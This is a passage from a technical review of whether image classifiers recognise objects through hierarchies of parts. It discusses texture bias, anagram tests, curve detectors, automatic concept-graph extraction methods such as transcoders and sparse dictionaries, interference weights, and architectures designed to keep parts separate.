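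The ResNet-50's score is low, but well above what it could get by guessing without using the arrangement of parts. If it recognised each picture 41% of the time, independently of the other, it would get both right in about 17% of the pairs. So a standard convolutional network does use the arrangement of parts to some extent. Its score might be higher on photographs, because these pictures imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background.

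The way a network is trained seems to matter a great deal to its anagram score. The ViT trained on labels is about as accurate on ImageNet as the SigLIP model of the same size, but the SigLIP model scored more than three times as high on the anagrams. The label-trained ViT did little better than the ResNet-50, so the gap between the best and worst networks is not simply a difference between transformers and convolutional networks. But training on repainted images, which greatly raised the preference for shape, had little or no effect on anagram scores.

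Doshi and colleagues also measured how similarly each layer responded to the two images in a pair. Some pairs showed different animals made from the same pieces, and others showed the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer, the shared pieces mattered more in early layers and the shared animal in late ones. In the ResNet-50, the shared pieces mattered more all the way to the last layer.

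In DINOv2, letting each image patch exchange information only with its close neighbours in the middle layers greatly reduced the anagram score, while blocking only the exchange between close neighbours had little effect.

This is the best available test of whether a network uses the overall arrangement of an image, but Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weaker test of part hierarchies. The pieces are squares rather than parts such as ears or legs, and a network might recognise the elephant by its outline without representing a trunk.

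A network that is sensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts need not also be sensitive to the arrangement of objects in a scene. *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) found that early stages of four convolutional networks were more sensitive to the layout of a scene and later stages to which objects it contained. *Stranger Things* (2026) measured how well DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, recognised one object of a pair. It compared pairs that usually have one arrangement, such as a rider above a horse, with pairs whose arrangement varies more. Arrangement had no measurable effect beyond that of how often the two objects appear together, but the two effects were hard to separate in the data. Nobody has yet tested recognition with the usual arrangement reversed, such as with the rider under the horse.

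### Part detectors in a network that prefers texture

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to windows above wheels, but the network usually classifies a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. Olah and colleagues knew of such results when they published their circuits. They write that many of the sceptical papers are careful, but that readers have taken them to mean that networks understand only texture. They also think that people misunderstand each other because they lack clear terms to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

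Their most detailed reply is the work on curves. *Curve Detectors* reports that brightness, colour and texture have little effect on how these units respond. Responses to simple drawn curves were up to 24 standard deviations above the average response to photographs. These units are plainly not texture detectors, so the network does not represent only texture.

This doesn't show that curves, or the car unit, determine the network's classification. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, accept that some units roughly correspond to parts of objects, but call the evidence of the time "fairly impressionistic". They add that the final layers, which produce the classification, are usually harder to interpret.

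A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a network's score for "car" is the sum of 3 points from a unit that requires windows above wheels, 2 from wheels anywhere, 2 from windows anywhere and 2 from shiny paint. An ordinary photograph of a car scores 9. If someone moves the wheels to the top, the first unit adds nothing and the score drops to 6. The network still answers "car" if the next best class, "sofa", scores 4. Reading the weights would therefore reveal a unit that depends on the arrangement of parts, even though scrambling the photograph does not change the answer.

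If the next best class is "truck", with 7, the same change to the network switches its answer to "truck". The effect of arrangement on the decision therefore depends on the alternative classes as well as on the units. This fits the finding that InceptionV1 made mistakes on right-facing animals after researchers removed its unit for a right-facing head and neck. It also explains why a test with 16 very different categories, such as bears and bicycles, may underestimate the role of arrangement, since fur and wheels are enough to tell those two apart.

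### Which versions of the principle survive

The curve and circle detectors, the losses from fine shuffling and the feature-scrambling experiments all support the idea that networks build larger shapes from smaller ones, at least for shapes of modest size. Even the BagNets are compatible with it, because a 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak, which the layers that process the patch can assemble from edges.

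The stronger claim that a classifier recognises an object by checking that its main parts are in the right places is probably wrong as a general account of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels. It is more accurate for classes such as water towers, which have no distinctive texture, and for tasks where knowing which parts are present doesn't help. Face recognition is the clearest example, since nearly all faces have two eyes, a nose and a mouth. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes in the layout of facial features. Both belong to families that are largely biased towards texture when trained on ImageNet.

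Like the face networks, the networks in the Random Hierarchy Model experiments couldn't rely on a texture like fur, because their symbols had no equivalent of one. Learning the hierarchy was therefore the only efficient way to get the labels right. ImageNet images can be classified in easier ways, and networks learn to use those when they work.

The strong claim may be true of how the best transformers on the anagram test behave. But a transformer computes anew for each image how much information to pass between any two patches. It may use the arrangement of parts far more than a convolutional network does, yet have nothing in its weights like the fixed place for the wheels that someone can look up in a convolutional template for a car.

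## Recovering concept graphs from trained networks

The Circuits researchers spent months on one family of curve detectors, and their method is too slow for a whole network. Other researchers have therefore written programs that draw the graph of features and connections automatically. Some infer the graph from a network's responses to images, and others start from its weights. The resulting graphs differ in what their nodes and arrows represent, and an arrow often doesn't mean "is a part of".

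### Patterns that keep their distance

A single channel in a network trained on horses may respond to both the head and the neck. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) separates these mixed responses by position. Each node in the graph is a part pattern, one of several places on the object where a channel tends to respond. Zhang and colleagues allow 20 or 40 patterns per channel in VGG-16, depending on the layer. They treat a channel's responses to an image as a cloud of points and fit one cluster to each pattern, with an extra category for noise.

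The program begins with the highest layer and works down. It links each pattern to the 15 patterns in the layer above that best predict where it will appear. If the upper pattern *V*′ turns up at position *p*<sub>*V*′</sub> in some image, the program expects the lower pattern *V* near

$$p_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'})$$

where *μ<sub>V</sub>* and *μ*<sub>*V*′</sub> are their usual positions. So if the head is 50 pixels further right than usual, the ear should be too. An edge records that two patterns occur together at a stable distance, much like a link in the shape vocabulary of Fidler and colleagues. The calculation uses none of the network's weights.

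Zhang and colleagues built graphs for VGG-16, two ResNets and part of an image generator, using 37 animal categories. In photographs of birds, they measured how much the distance from a pattern to the bird's head, back and tail varied between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. This variation averaged 0.064 for patterns from VGG-16 and 0.140 for whole channels. A detector built on the patterns and trained on only three labelled heads located birds' heads with an error of 0.086, compared with 0.233 for a method that selects whole channels. A version that used part labels to find its patterns had a similar error of 0.092.

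The patterns are clearly useful for finding parts. The comparison of distances somewhat overstates their advantage, because the program chooses patterns for their stable positions, and because Zhang and colleagues compared the best 500 of about 61,000 patterns with the best 500 of about 2,000 channels. The bigger problem is that all these tests evaluate the graph's nodes, not the edges between them. A horse's ear and muzzle keep a stable distance because of the animal's anatomy, so the graph could link them even if no weight in the network connected the two.

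### Wheels, asphalt and tow trucks

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses the network itself to calculate the edges. The method takes 50 images of one class and cuts them into segments by grouping positions where a layer responds similarly. It then passes each segment through the network on a blank background, averages the layer's responses over all positions, and clusters the results. Each cluster's centre is a node, which can involve any number of units, so the method doesn't assume that each unit has one meaning.

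Suppose one node stands for wheels and a node in a later layer stands for trucks. The program trains a linear classifier to tell the earlier layer's responses to wheel segments from its responses to random images, which gives a direction for "wheel". For each truck segment, it then uses gradients to check whether a small step in the wheel direction would bring the later layer's response closer to the centre of the truck cluster. The edge weight is the share of truck segments for which it would. The weight ignores the size of the effect, so a step that helps very slightly on every segment gets a higher weight than one that helps a lot on half of them.

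The concept graphs that Kowal and colleagues examined use the same sort of arrow for parts, kinds and surroundings, so a person has to look at the pictures to tell which is which. In VGG-16's graph for tow trucks, nodes for wheels and asphalt both lead to a node labeled "wheel on the road". That label is probably a fair description of what the network detects, but a road is not part of a truck. In InceptionV1's graph for jays, a late layer has one node for blue jays and another for other jays, and both of these kinds lead to "jay". By the last layers, the graphs had shrunk to about two nodes per class, usually one for the object and one for its background.

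To test the nodes, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one concept in each of four layers and found that accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To test the edges, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class, and found that concepts with stronger paths tended to produce higher class scores when the input contained only their segments. But because this test averages over all paths, the correlation would hardly change if a particular edge, such as the wheel-to-truck connection, were wrong.

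### Switching off one unit at a time

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses ordinary units as nodes, which makes it easier to say where in the network something happens. The method starts with a single image and selects the units whose response to it is in the top 1% of their responses to all images. From each of these units, it works forward layer by layer, keeping the connections that pass two tests.

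For the first test, the program sets the source unit to zero and records how far each unit in the next layer drops. A target unit's score is its share of the total drop. If three units drop by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program counts any rise as zero, so the graph leaves out inhibitory connections. It would not show those between InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing dog-head units, for example.

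The other test compares the images that activate the two units most:

$$\frac{|\text{top images of source} \,\cap\, \text{top images of target}|}{|\text{top images of source}|}$$

The program keeps the connection only if this overlap is above the average for the layer. Kwon and colleagues added the condition to remove connections that make no sense to a person, but it also favours connections between units that respond to more and less specific versions of the same thing, because the images that most excite them overlap much more. The images that most excite a detector for short horizontal edges are unlikely to be the ones that most excite a detector for cars, even if every car detector depends on horizontal edges. Their examples are consistent with this. A circuit for a picture of a peacock goes from broad blue tones to blue scales to blue decorative patterns, becoming more specific at each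 step without assembling anything from parts.

For 100 images, Kwon and colleagues switched off every unit in the circuits they had found. ResNet-50's average class score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random units reduced it to 15.66, and switching off units from outside the circuits reduced it to 16.12. Across four convolutional networks, the average drops were 8.60 for circuit units, 2.35 for random units and 1.74 for units outside the circuits. These differences are large, but the circuits start from the units that respond most strongly to the image, and switching off active units should lower the score more than switching off less active ones. A comparison with equally active units from outside the circuits would be fairer.

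They tested the edges directly in the last block of ResNet-50. The network performed worse when they removed the highest-scoring edges first, although a rival method based on gradients found edges that mattered slightly more. Of 33 people asked to judge the circuits, more than 90% found the edges appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of Kowal and colleagues. These judgments are good evidence that people can read the graphs, but they don't show that the network works that way, because the overlap condition selects for plausible graphs.

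### Singular vectors and a hierarchy of classes

None of these programs reads an edge from the weights. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, start with the weights of a single layer. They write each unit's template as one long row, so a layer with *d* units, *c* input channels and templates *k* pixels across becomes a table with *d* rows and *ck*² columns. They then apply the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into independent directions:

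$$W = U S V^{T}$$

Each column of *V* is a pattern in the input patch. The matching column of *U* is the pattern of unit responses it produces, and the matching singular value in *S* is the factor by which the layer amplifies the input pattern.

For example, suppose one unit has weights of 2 and 1 on two inputs, and another has weights of 1 and 2. If both inputs are 1, both units output 3. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the units output 1 and −1. The layer therefore triples what the inputs have in common and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Both facts depend on the two units together, so they are easy to miss when looking at each unit separately.

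Praggastis and colleagues suggest that the directions with large singular values are the network's most important features. To relate these directions to classes, they run images through the network. A direction is significant for an image if its average strength over all positions is above a threshold, and significant for a class if this holds for most of the class's images, usually 75%. One direction ranks above another if it is significant for all of the other's classes and at least one more.

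A small network trained on handwritten digits had ten significant directions in its second layer, and these fell into four groups. The top group was significant for all ten digits, and the other groups were significant for fewer. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the directions shared by living things seemed to have softer edges than those shared by vehicles.

This ranking is much closer to a category hierarchy than to a part hierarchy. It compares directions within the same layer and depends only on which classes share them. If one direction responds to wheels and another to the flat bed of a truck, the wheel direction ranks higher because cars have wheels too. The ranking doesn't connect a wheel to the truck it belongs to or to the curves that make up its rim.

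The method also relies less on the weights than its name suggests, because it needs images to determine which directions matter for which classes. The directions are also partly arbitrary, because a unit can be scaled up without changing what a ReLU network computes, and this turns the top singular vector towards that unit's template.

### Three features in a plane

Even if a program has found the right features and only needs to read the weights between them, superposition can still spoil the result, because a later layer that uses one feature also picks up some of the others.

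The smallest useful example has three features, say wheels, fur and sky, stored in two numbers (which can be negative, as they can before a ReLU). The best the network can do is to spread the features evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\text{wheels} = (1,\, 0), \quad \text{fur} = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \quad \text{sky} = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

A unit that needs to know about wheels has the template (1, 0). It scores 1 for wheels, but −0.5 for fur and −0.5 for sky. If *D* is the table with these three directions as its columns, the scores for reading every feature are

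$$D^{T} D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With perfect separation, every off-diagonal entry would be zero. When only one feature is present, the other two readings are negative, so a ReLU removes the error. When wheels and fur appear together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features appear, the stored numbers add up to zero, the same as for a blank scene. These errors are tolerable if the features rarely occur together.

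The table could mislead someone drawing a graph, because it shows fur and sky each inhibiting the wheel detector with a weight of −0.5. These weights are only a side effect of representing three features in two dimensions. A trained curve detector does use negative weights to reject curves of the opposite orientation, but the numbers look the same in both cases. With more features and more dimensions, some of the accidental weights are positive, and a reader could mistake the features they connect to a detector for parts of the object it detects.

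Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights and suspect that they may be the main obstacle to describing a whole network rather than its response to one input. In a model that squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the accidental weights overlapped in size with the ones the task required, so no size cut-off could separate them. The most principled way to tell them apart is to remove each weight and see whether the network gets worse, but this takes too much computation for a large network. Olah and colleagues therefore compared methods that need less computation, including measuring how often a connection has any effect on real inputs. They describe the work as very preliminary.

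A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer model trained on real text to predict the next word piece. The largest direct weight from the piece "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only do harm. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were among the most helpful. But when the researchers ranked weights by their effect on the model's predictions for real text, they could remove the bottom 70% and lose almost nothing.

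### What sparse dictionaries found in InceptionV1

Before anyone can worry about the weights between features, someone has to find the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a sparse dictionary for one layer. In a convolutional layer, let *x* be the list of all channels' responses at one position. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

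where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. An encoder calculates the activities by matching *x* against a template for each feature and cutting off negative results, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the error of the approximation but also penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. There can be several times as many features as channels.

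In the example with three features, a dictionary with three entries is enough to recover the correct activity. When only wheels are present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negatives to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0. However, the −0.5s remain in the weights.

Gorton trained dictionaries on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activity sampled from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Besides finding the missing curve detectors, the dictionaries clarified some units that had confused researchers in the original project. One unit that Olah and colleagues could not categorise in 2020 contributes to several features, including brightness gradients at different angles and colour contrasts. Another unit responds to boundaries, more strongly when one side is fur. The dictionary split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur, both in the same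 orientation.

A bigger problem for anyone reading weights is that many of InceptionV1's features seem to be spread across branches. Most of the network's layers consist of several parallel branches with templates of different sizes. Gorton at first assumed that each feature would stay in the branch that suited it best, but a dictionary trained on a whole layer showed otherwise. In the layer with the curve detectors, even the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 templates had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curves were among the most concentrated features, which may be one reason why the original project could read them so well from individual units.

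Features may also spread over several layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples and suggests automated interpretation as one way to understand the whole network. None of these dictionaries shows how a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in the next.

### Replacing part of the network

A transcoder is a dictionary that learns a step of a network's computation by predicting the output of part of the network from its input. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the same layer activity it reads. A transcoder's weights show what each feature reads and writes. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to the outputs of later layers. *Circuit Tracing* introduced this version in 2025 for language models, where it replaces parts of the original network to form what the paper calls a replacement model.

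Chen and colleagues' September 2026 study of vision transformers is the clearest attempt to extract a graph of visual concepts from weights. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which an earlier 2026 paper, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, also applied to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, attention moves information between patches, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each patch separately. Both add their results to these numbers. The transcoder imitates only the MLPs.

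Let *x<sup>l</sup>* be the input to the MLP in layer *l*. The transcoder calculates its features *z<sup>l</sup>* and its estimate of the MLP's output as

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

where *φ* sets anything below a learned threshold to zero. Chen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet with a dictionary size of 6,144. Larger dictionaries imitated the MLPs more closely, but their features were harder to interpret, so the number of concepts in the graph is partly the researchers' choice.

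An edge from feature *s* to a later feature *t* then needs no images:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum adds up everything *s* writes into the layers between the two features. The angle brackets stand for ordinary template matching, but with the template of *t* applied to another feature's output instead of a patch of pixels. If *s* writes (1, 0) into one layer and (1, 2) into the next, and *t* has the template (1, 1), the total written is (2, 2) and the edge is 4.

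All features share the same running list, so they interfere with one another just as wheels, fur and sky did. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each edge by the probability that both features are active at once:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

Multiplying each edge's weight by how often its two features coincide reduces a weight of 5 to 0.005 if they coincide once in a thousand cases, and a weight of 1 to 0.1 if they coincide once in ten. The edge that was originally weaker is now 20 times larger.

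### What the ablations show

To test the graph, they fixed ten earlier features per class at their average values. The table compares the resulting accuracy of CLIP, DINO (trained on images without labels) and a supervised ViT (trained with ImageNet labels). It also includes two controls, in which they chose the features at random or by co-activation alone.

| Features chosen by | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
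|---|---|---|---|
| no ablation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| chance | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| weight times co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

For CLIP and the supervised ViT, combining weights with co-activation did far more damage than using either alone. The row for co-activation alone is an important control because frequently active features are bound to matter more on average. It shows that the weights add information that co-activation counts lack. It also shows that raw weights were only a modest guide, about as good as knowing which features tend to appear together.

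The DINO result is less convincing. Accuracy fell to 0.62 with the combination and 0.67 with raw weights, but this gap of 0.05 may be due to chance, since removing random features from CLIP raised accuracy by 0.06.

The ablations remove features rather than edges. If fixing a wheel feature at its average makes the network worse at recognising buses, the feature matters for buses, but possibly through some route other than the edge used to select it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph does not fully capture causes.

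They also use the product's two factors separately, to look for features the network relies on but shouldn't. In the supervised ViT, "graffiti" has a large weight for freight cars and "bird feeder" has one for hummingbirds, although neither often appears with its class in the photographs they collected. They call such connections spurious correlations, and earlier work had found the same two. But when they build the graph, they also treat a large weight between features that rarely coincide as a sign of interference. Graffiti might push the network towards "freight car", or the weight might be an accident that almost never has any effect. The two numbers aren't enough to tell which is true, and someone would have to paint graffiti on pictures of other things and check how the network classifies them.

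Chen and colleagues did run a causal test for backgrounds. A classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land, because most of its training pictures of waterbirds showed them on water. They traced the circuits on actual images, rather than reading them from the weights alone, and found the features that were active in the circuits for only one kind of background. Fixing these features at their averages raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 71%, and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 22%. So the features they found carry information about the background, and a person can use them to change how the network behaves.

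### A graph of the substitute

Chen and colleagues also give a graph for a single picture of a school bus. It runs from colours and textures through wheels and windows to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The graph looks like a textbook part hierarchy except in its last step, which goes from a general category to a more specific one, since a school bus is a kind of working vehicle. Their illustration of a typical path, from fur texture to four-legged animal to dog, also ends by moving from a general category to a more specific one.

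The graph also does not show that the wheels are below the windows. To keep it readable, Chen and colleagues sum each feature's connections over all positions. The edges read from the weights never had positions, because an MLP processes each patch separately. Attention combines information from different patches, such as a wheel in one and a window in another. The transcoder does not imitate attention, so the graph probably leaves out much of whatever a transformer represents about how the parts of a bus fit together.

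The resulting graph describes the transcoder, a second network trained to give similar outputs, which it may compute differently. Suppose the original network passes a signal unchanged from feature A in one layer to B in the next and then to C. In the transcoder, A can write directly to all three layers' outputs. This takes one active feature instead of three, and training favors low activity. The outputs are still correct, but two of the three steps are missing from the graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), a paper on how to distribute features between layers, cites an argument that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn some kind of unfaithful circuit.

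### The same method in a convolutional network

A convolutional network would make some of this easier. It has no attention, and its weights already connect different positions. Suppose someone has trained a sparse dictionary for each of two neighbouring layers. Let *d<sub>s</sub>* be the direction of feature *s* in the earlier layer, *e<sub>t</sub>* the encoder's template for feature *t* in the later one, and *K<sub>δ</sub>* the table of the network's own weights between the two layers at offset *δ*. The edge is then

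$$w_{s \to t}(\delta) = e_t \cdot K_\delta\, d_s$$

A 5 by 5 template has 25 offsets, so each pair of features gets a grid of weights like the ones for the curve detectors. A grid could show wheels at the bottom of a car even if the network spreads "car" over units that mostly detect dogs. The weights in the middle of the formula come from the original network, so less of the graph depends on a substitute.

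If the later dictionary is applied to the layer's scores before the ReLU, the formula is accurate except for the earlier dictionary's errors. If it is applied after the ReLU, as is usual, the edges are again expanded weights and can cancel out. In InceptionV1, each dictionary would also have to cover all of a layer's branches, for the reason Gorton found.

Max pooling can also scramble a feature that is spread over several units, because it takes the largest response of each unit separately. Suppose a car produces responses of 1 and 1 in two dog units, and a beagle next to it produces 2 and 0. After pooling, the responses are 2 and 1, which match neither the car nor the beagle.

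The encoder could instead take input from a wider area. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a convolutional transcoder whose encoder reads a neighbourhood of positions and whose decoder uses the same dictionary at every position. Despite its name, this transcoder reconstructs the layer it reads, so it has no edges to the next layer. Its encoder could also combine some of the parts itself, and those combinations would reflect the dictionary rather than the network.

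None of this removes interference, so the edges would probably still need to be weighted by how often features are active together, now separately for each offset. That would lower a large accidental weight from fur to cars, because fur seldom appears where a car's wheels should be. It would not lower the weight from asphalt to cars, because asphalt is under nearly every car in the photographs.

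## Networks designed or trained to keep parts separate

Asphalt in an image helps predict a car, so ordinary training rewards a network for using it. Researchers can change what training rewards, or change the network's design, to make parts easier to find. These methods produce a different network, whereas sparse dictionaries are fitted after training and leave the original network unchanged.

Designing or training a network to keep parts separate can serve three different goals. The first is units with clear names, such as a unit that responds only to birds' heads. The second is connections that are few enough to read. The third is a parse of a particular image, which assigns this wheel to this car. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a clearly named unit can still have thousands of weights, and a correct parse doesn't show how the weights produced it.

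### An airliner next to a coffee mug

In *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017), the AI company Vicarious tested whether a network's response to an object depends on what is beside it. As a coffee mug moved towards an airliner, VGG's responses changed even inside the airliner's outline.

The company's research paper, *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, calls a layer compositional if

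$$\phi(m \cdot X) = p(m) \cdot \phi(X)$$

Here *X* is the image, *m* is a mask with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, *φ* gives the layer's responses, and *p*(*m*) is the mask shrunk to the layer's size. The left side is the layer's responses when everything except the airliner is erased from the image. The right side is the layer's responses to the whole image, keeping only those at the airliner's position.

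Training uses two copies of the network with the same weights. One receives the whole picture and the other a single object on a blank background. Both learn to classify what they receive, and a penalty grows with the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. If a unit responds to the airliner with 5 when the mug is there and 3 when it isn't, the difference adds 4 to the penalty, before scaling. The equation can't hold for every mask, because each response could then depend only on its own spot in the image, so the masks used in training were outlines of whole objects. Someone has to draw those outlines, and training took about 50% longer.

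They tested the method on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Average precision was 0.389 for the best ordinary network and 0.660 for the new one. When they pasted the objects into unrelated photographs, the scores fell to 0.144 and 0.256, losses of 63% and 61%. By this measure, the training greatly improved recognition but didn't make the network much less dependent on context. The new network's advantage nearly disappeared for small objects. All the networks started from random weights, so the results don't show how much the method would add to a network already trained on ImageNet.

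Vicarious suggests that the same idea could work for parts. Responses at a wheel's position would then have to ignore the rest of the car, so a layer under that constraint couldn't have a unit there for the whole car. Masks for parts would therefore have to apply to earlier layers than masks for objects. Even then, the penalty wouldn't give any unit a single meaning or reduce the number of connections.

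### A map of where the parts should be

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced VGG-16's final classification layers with an explicit model of parts and called the result a CompositionalNet.

At each position, VGG-16 produces a list of channel responses. The method scales these lists to the same overall size and clusters them. Image patches in the same cluster often look alike, and many clusters resemble parts, such as tyres. For each class, the model then stores how likely each cluster is at each position:

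$$p(f_p) = \sum_k \alpha_{p,k}\; p(f_p \mid k)$$

Here *f<sub>p</sub>* is the list of responses at position *p*, and *α<sub>p,k</sub>* is the weight given to cluster *k* there. A large weight for tyres at the lower left means a tyre is likely there under the model. Each class has four maps of these weights, which tend to represent different viewpoints, and the best-fitting map determines the score.

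The model also includes an occluder model, which scores each position as if something were in front of the object. At each position, it uses whichever explanation fits better. Suppose the "car" map has log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −9 at three positions, because a pedestrian covers the last one, and the "bus" map has −3 at all three. Without the occluder model, the totals are −11 for "car" and −9 for "bus", so "bus" wins. If the occluder model gives −4 everywhere, that replaces the car's −9 and raises its total to −6. The bus's total stays at −9, so "car" wins.

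The table shows accuracy on MS-COCO photographs of vehicles, grouped by how much of the vehicle is hidden. For half of the rows, Kortylewski and colleagues trained the models on images with objects and patches pasted over them.

| Network and training | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unobstructed images | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| CompositionalNet, unobstructed images | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
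| VGG-16, pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet, pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The part model helps most when the network has never seen a hidden vehicle in training. Adding pasted occluders to the training images reduces much of its advantage. The last column covers only 73 photographs, so the final difference there is 66 correct answers against 59. The part model does not reduce accuracy on fully visible vehicles, but an earlier version, which reduced the features to binary values, reached only 92.1% on fully visible vehicles in another collection, where VGG-16 reached 99.2%.

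As in a deformable part model, each number in the new classifying layer has a defined role. The model also gives a rough parse of each image, since it selects a viewpoint and marks which areas are hidden. But it has only one level of parts, and it still uses an ordinary network's weights to turn pixels into a "tyre" cluster. The maps cover the whole picture, including the ground, so asphalt could have a large number at the bottom of the car map.

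### One part for each unit

Another approach makes the units easier to name. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) added a training loss that pushes each unit in a high layer towards one object part, without using part labels. The resulting units could represent only small, roughly round areas. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen et al., 2021) removed this restriction. Its method sorts a layer's units into groups. The loss encourages units in the same group to respond to the same part or region, and units in different groups to respond to different ones.

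They tested the units against outlines of areas such as the head, torso, legs and background. If *P<sub>j</sub>* is the share of a unit's active area that falls on area *j*, its inconsistency is

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

A unit that responds only to heads scores 0. A unit with 80% of its activity on the head and 20% on the torso scores about 0.50, and one with activity spread evenly over four areas scores 1.39. A network could get a good score by responding to very little of each image, so Shen and colleagues compared networks whose units covered similar amounts of the image.

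Their units were more consistent than those of ordinary networks and of the 2017 method. Ordinary units did little better than a control that mixed up responses from different images. This doesn't show that ordinary units can't be named, because the test only covers large body areas. A good curve detector would respond all over a dog and score badly.

The loss in accuracy was small in percentage points. For VGG-16, accuracy at telling one kind of animal from other images fell from 98.66% to 97.12%, so errors more than doubled. Accuracy at telling several kinds of animal apart fell from 89.71% to 87.51%, the largest drop in the main comparison, while one other network improved slightly. Both tasks are easy compared with ImageNet classification. Shen and colleagues limited the harder test to animals because, with many categories, each category would get very few units.

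They also applied the loss to only one layer. A unit that detects heads at the top of VGG-16 still has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 incoming weights, and nothing pushes most of those weights toward zero or gives the units below clear meanings.

### Drawing a skull with 343 weights

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent attempt to produce networks with few connections. Each network learns to redraw a single picture, such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple, rather than to classify images. It takes a pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every pixel produces the picture, along with a picture for each hidden unit, so a person can see what each unit contributes.

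The skull, butterfly and apple come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these evolved networks are organised very differently from networks trained in the usual way to draw the same pictures. In the evolved networks, units often correspond to sensible features and changing one weight tends to change the picture in a meaningful way, whereas the trained networks are more like patchworks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the evolved kind is also less prone to lose what it has learned when it learns something new.

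Do and colleagues looked for conditions under which ordinary training would find the tidier solution. They trained a fully connected network, compared the images produced by units in the same layer, and deleted one unit from each sufficiently similar pair. They then trained the remaining units and repeated the process. The similarity threshold was low, at 0.05 in a layer with 20 active units. For the skull, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units produced cleaner, often symmetrical shapes.

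Other pruning methods left similar numbers of weights without the same structure, so having few connections isn't enough to produce it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) similarly reports that pruning vision transformers split their weights into more separate groups but did not simplify the circuits for individual classes. Training with sparse weights seems to work better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that sparse language models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar performance.

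The method's success also depended on the network's depth. For the skull, it produced a tidy structure with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13, and the best depth differed between pictures. Do and colleagues could estimate the best depth from how well the picture compresses, but they allow a margin of six layers either way, so one still has to try many depths.

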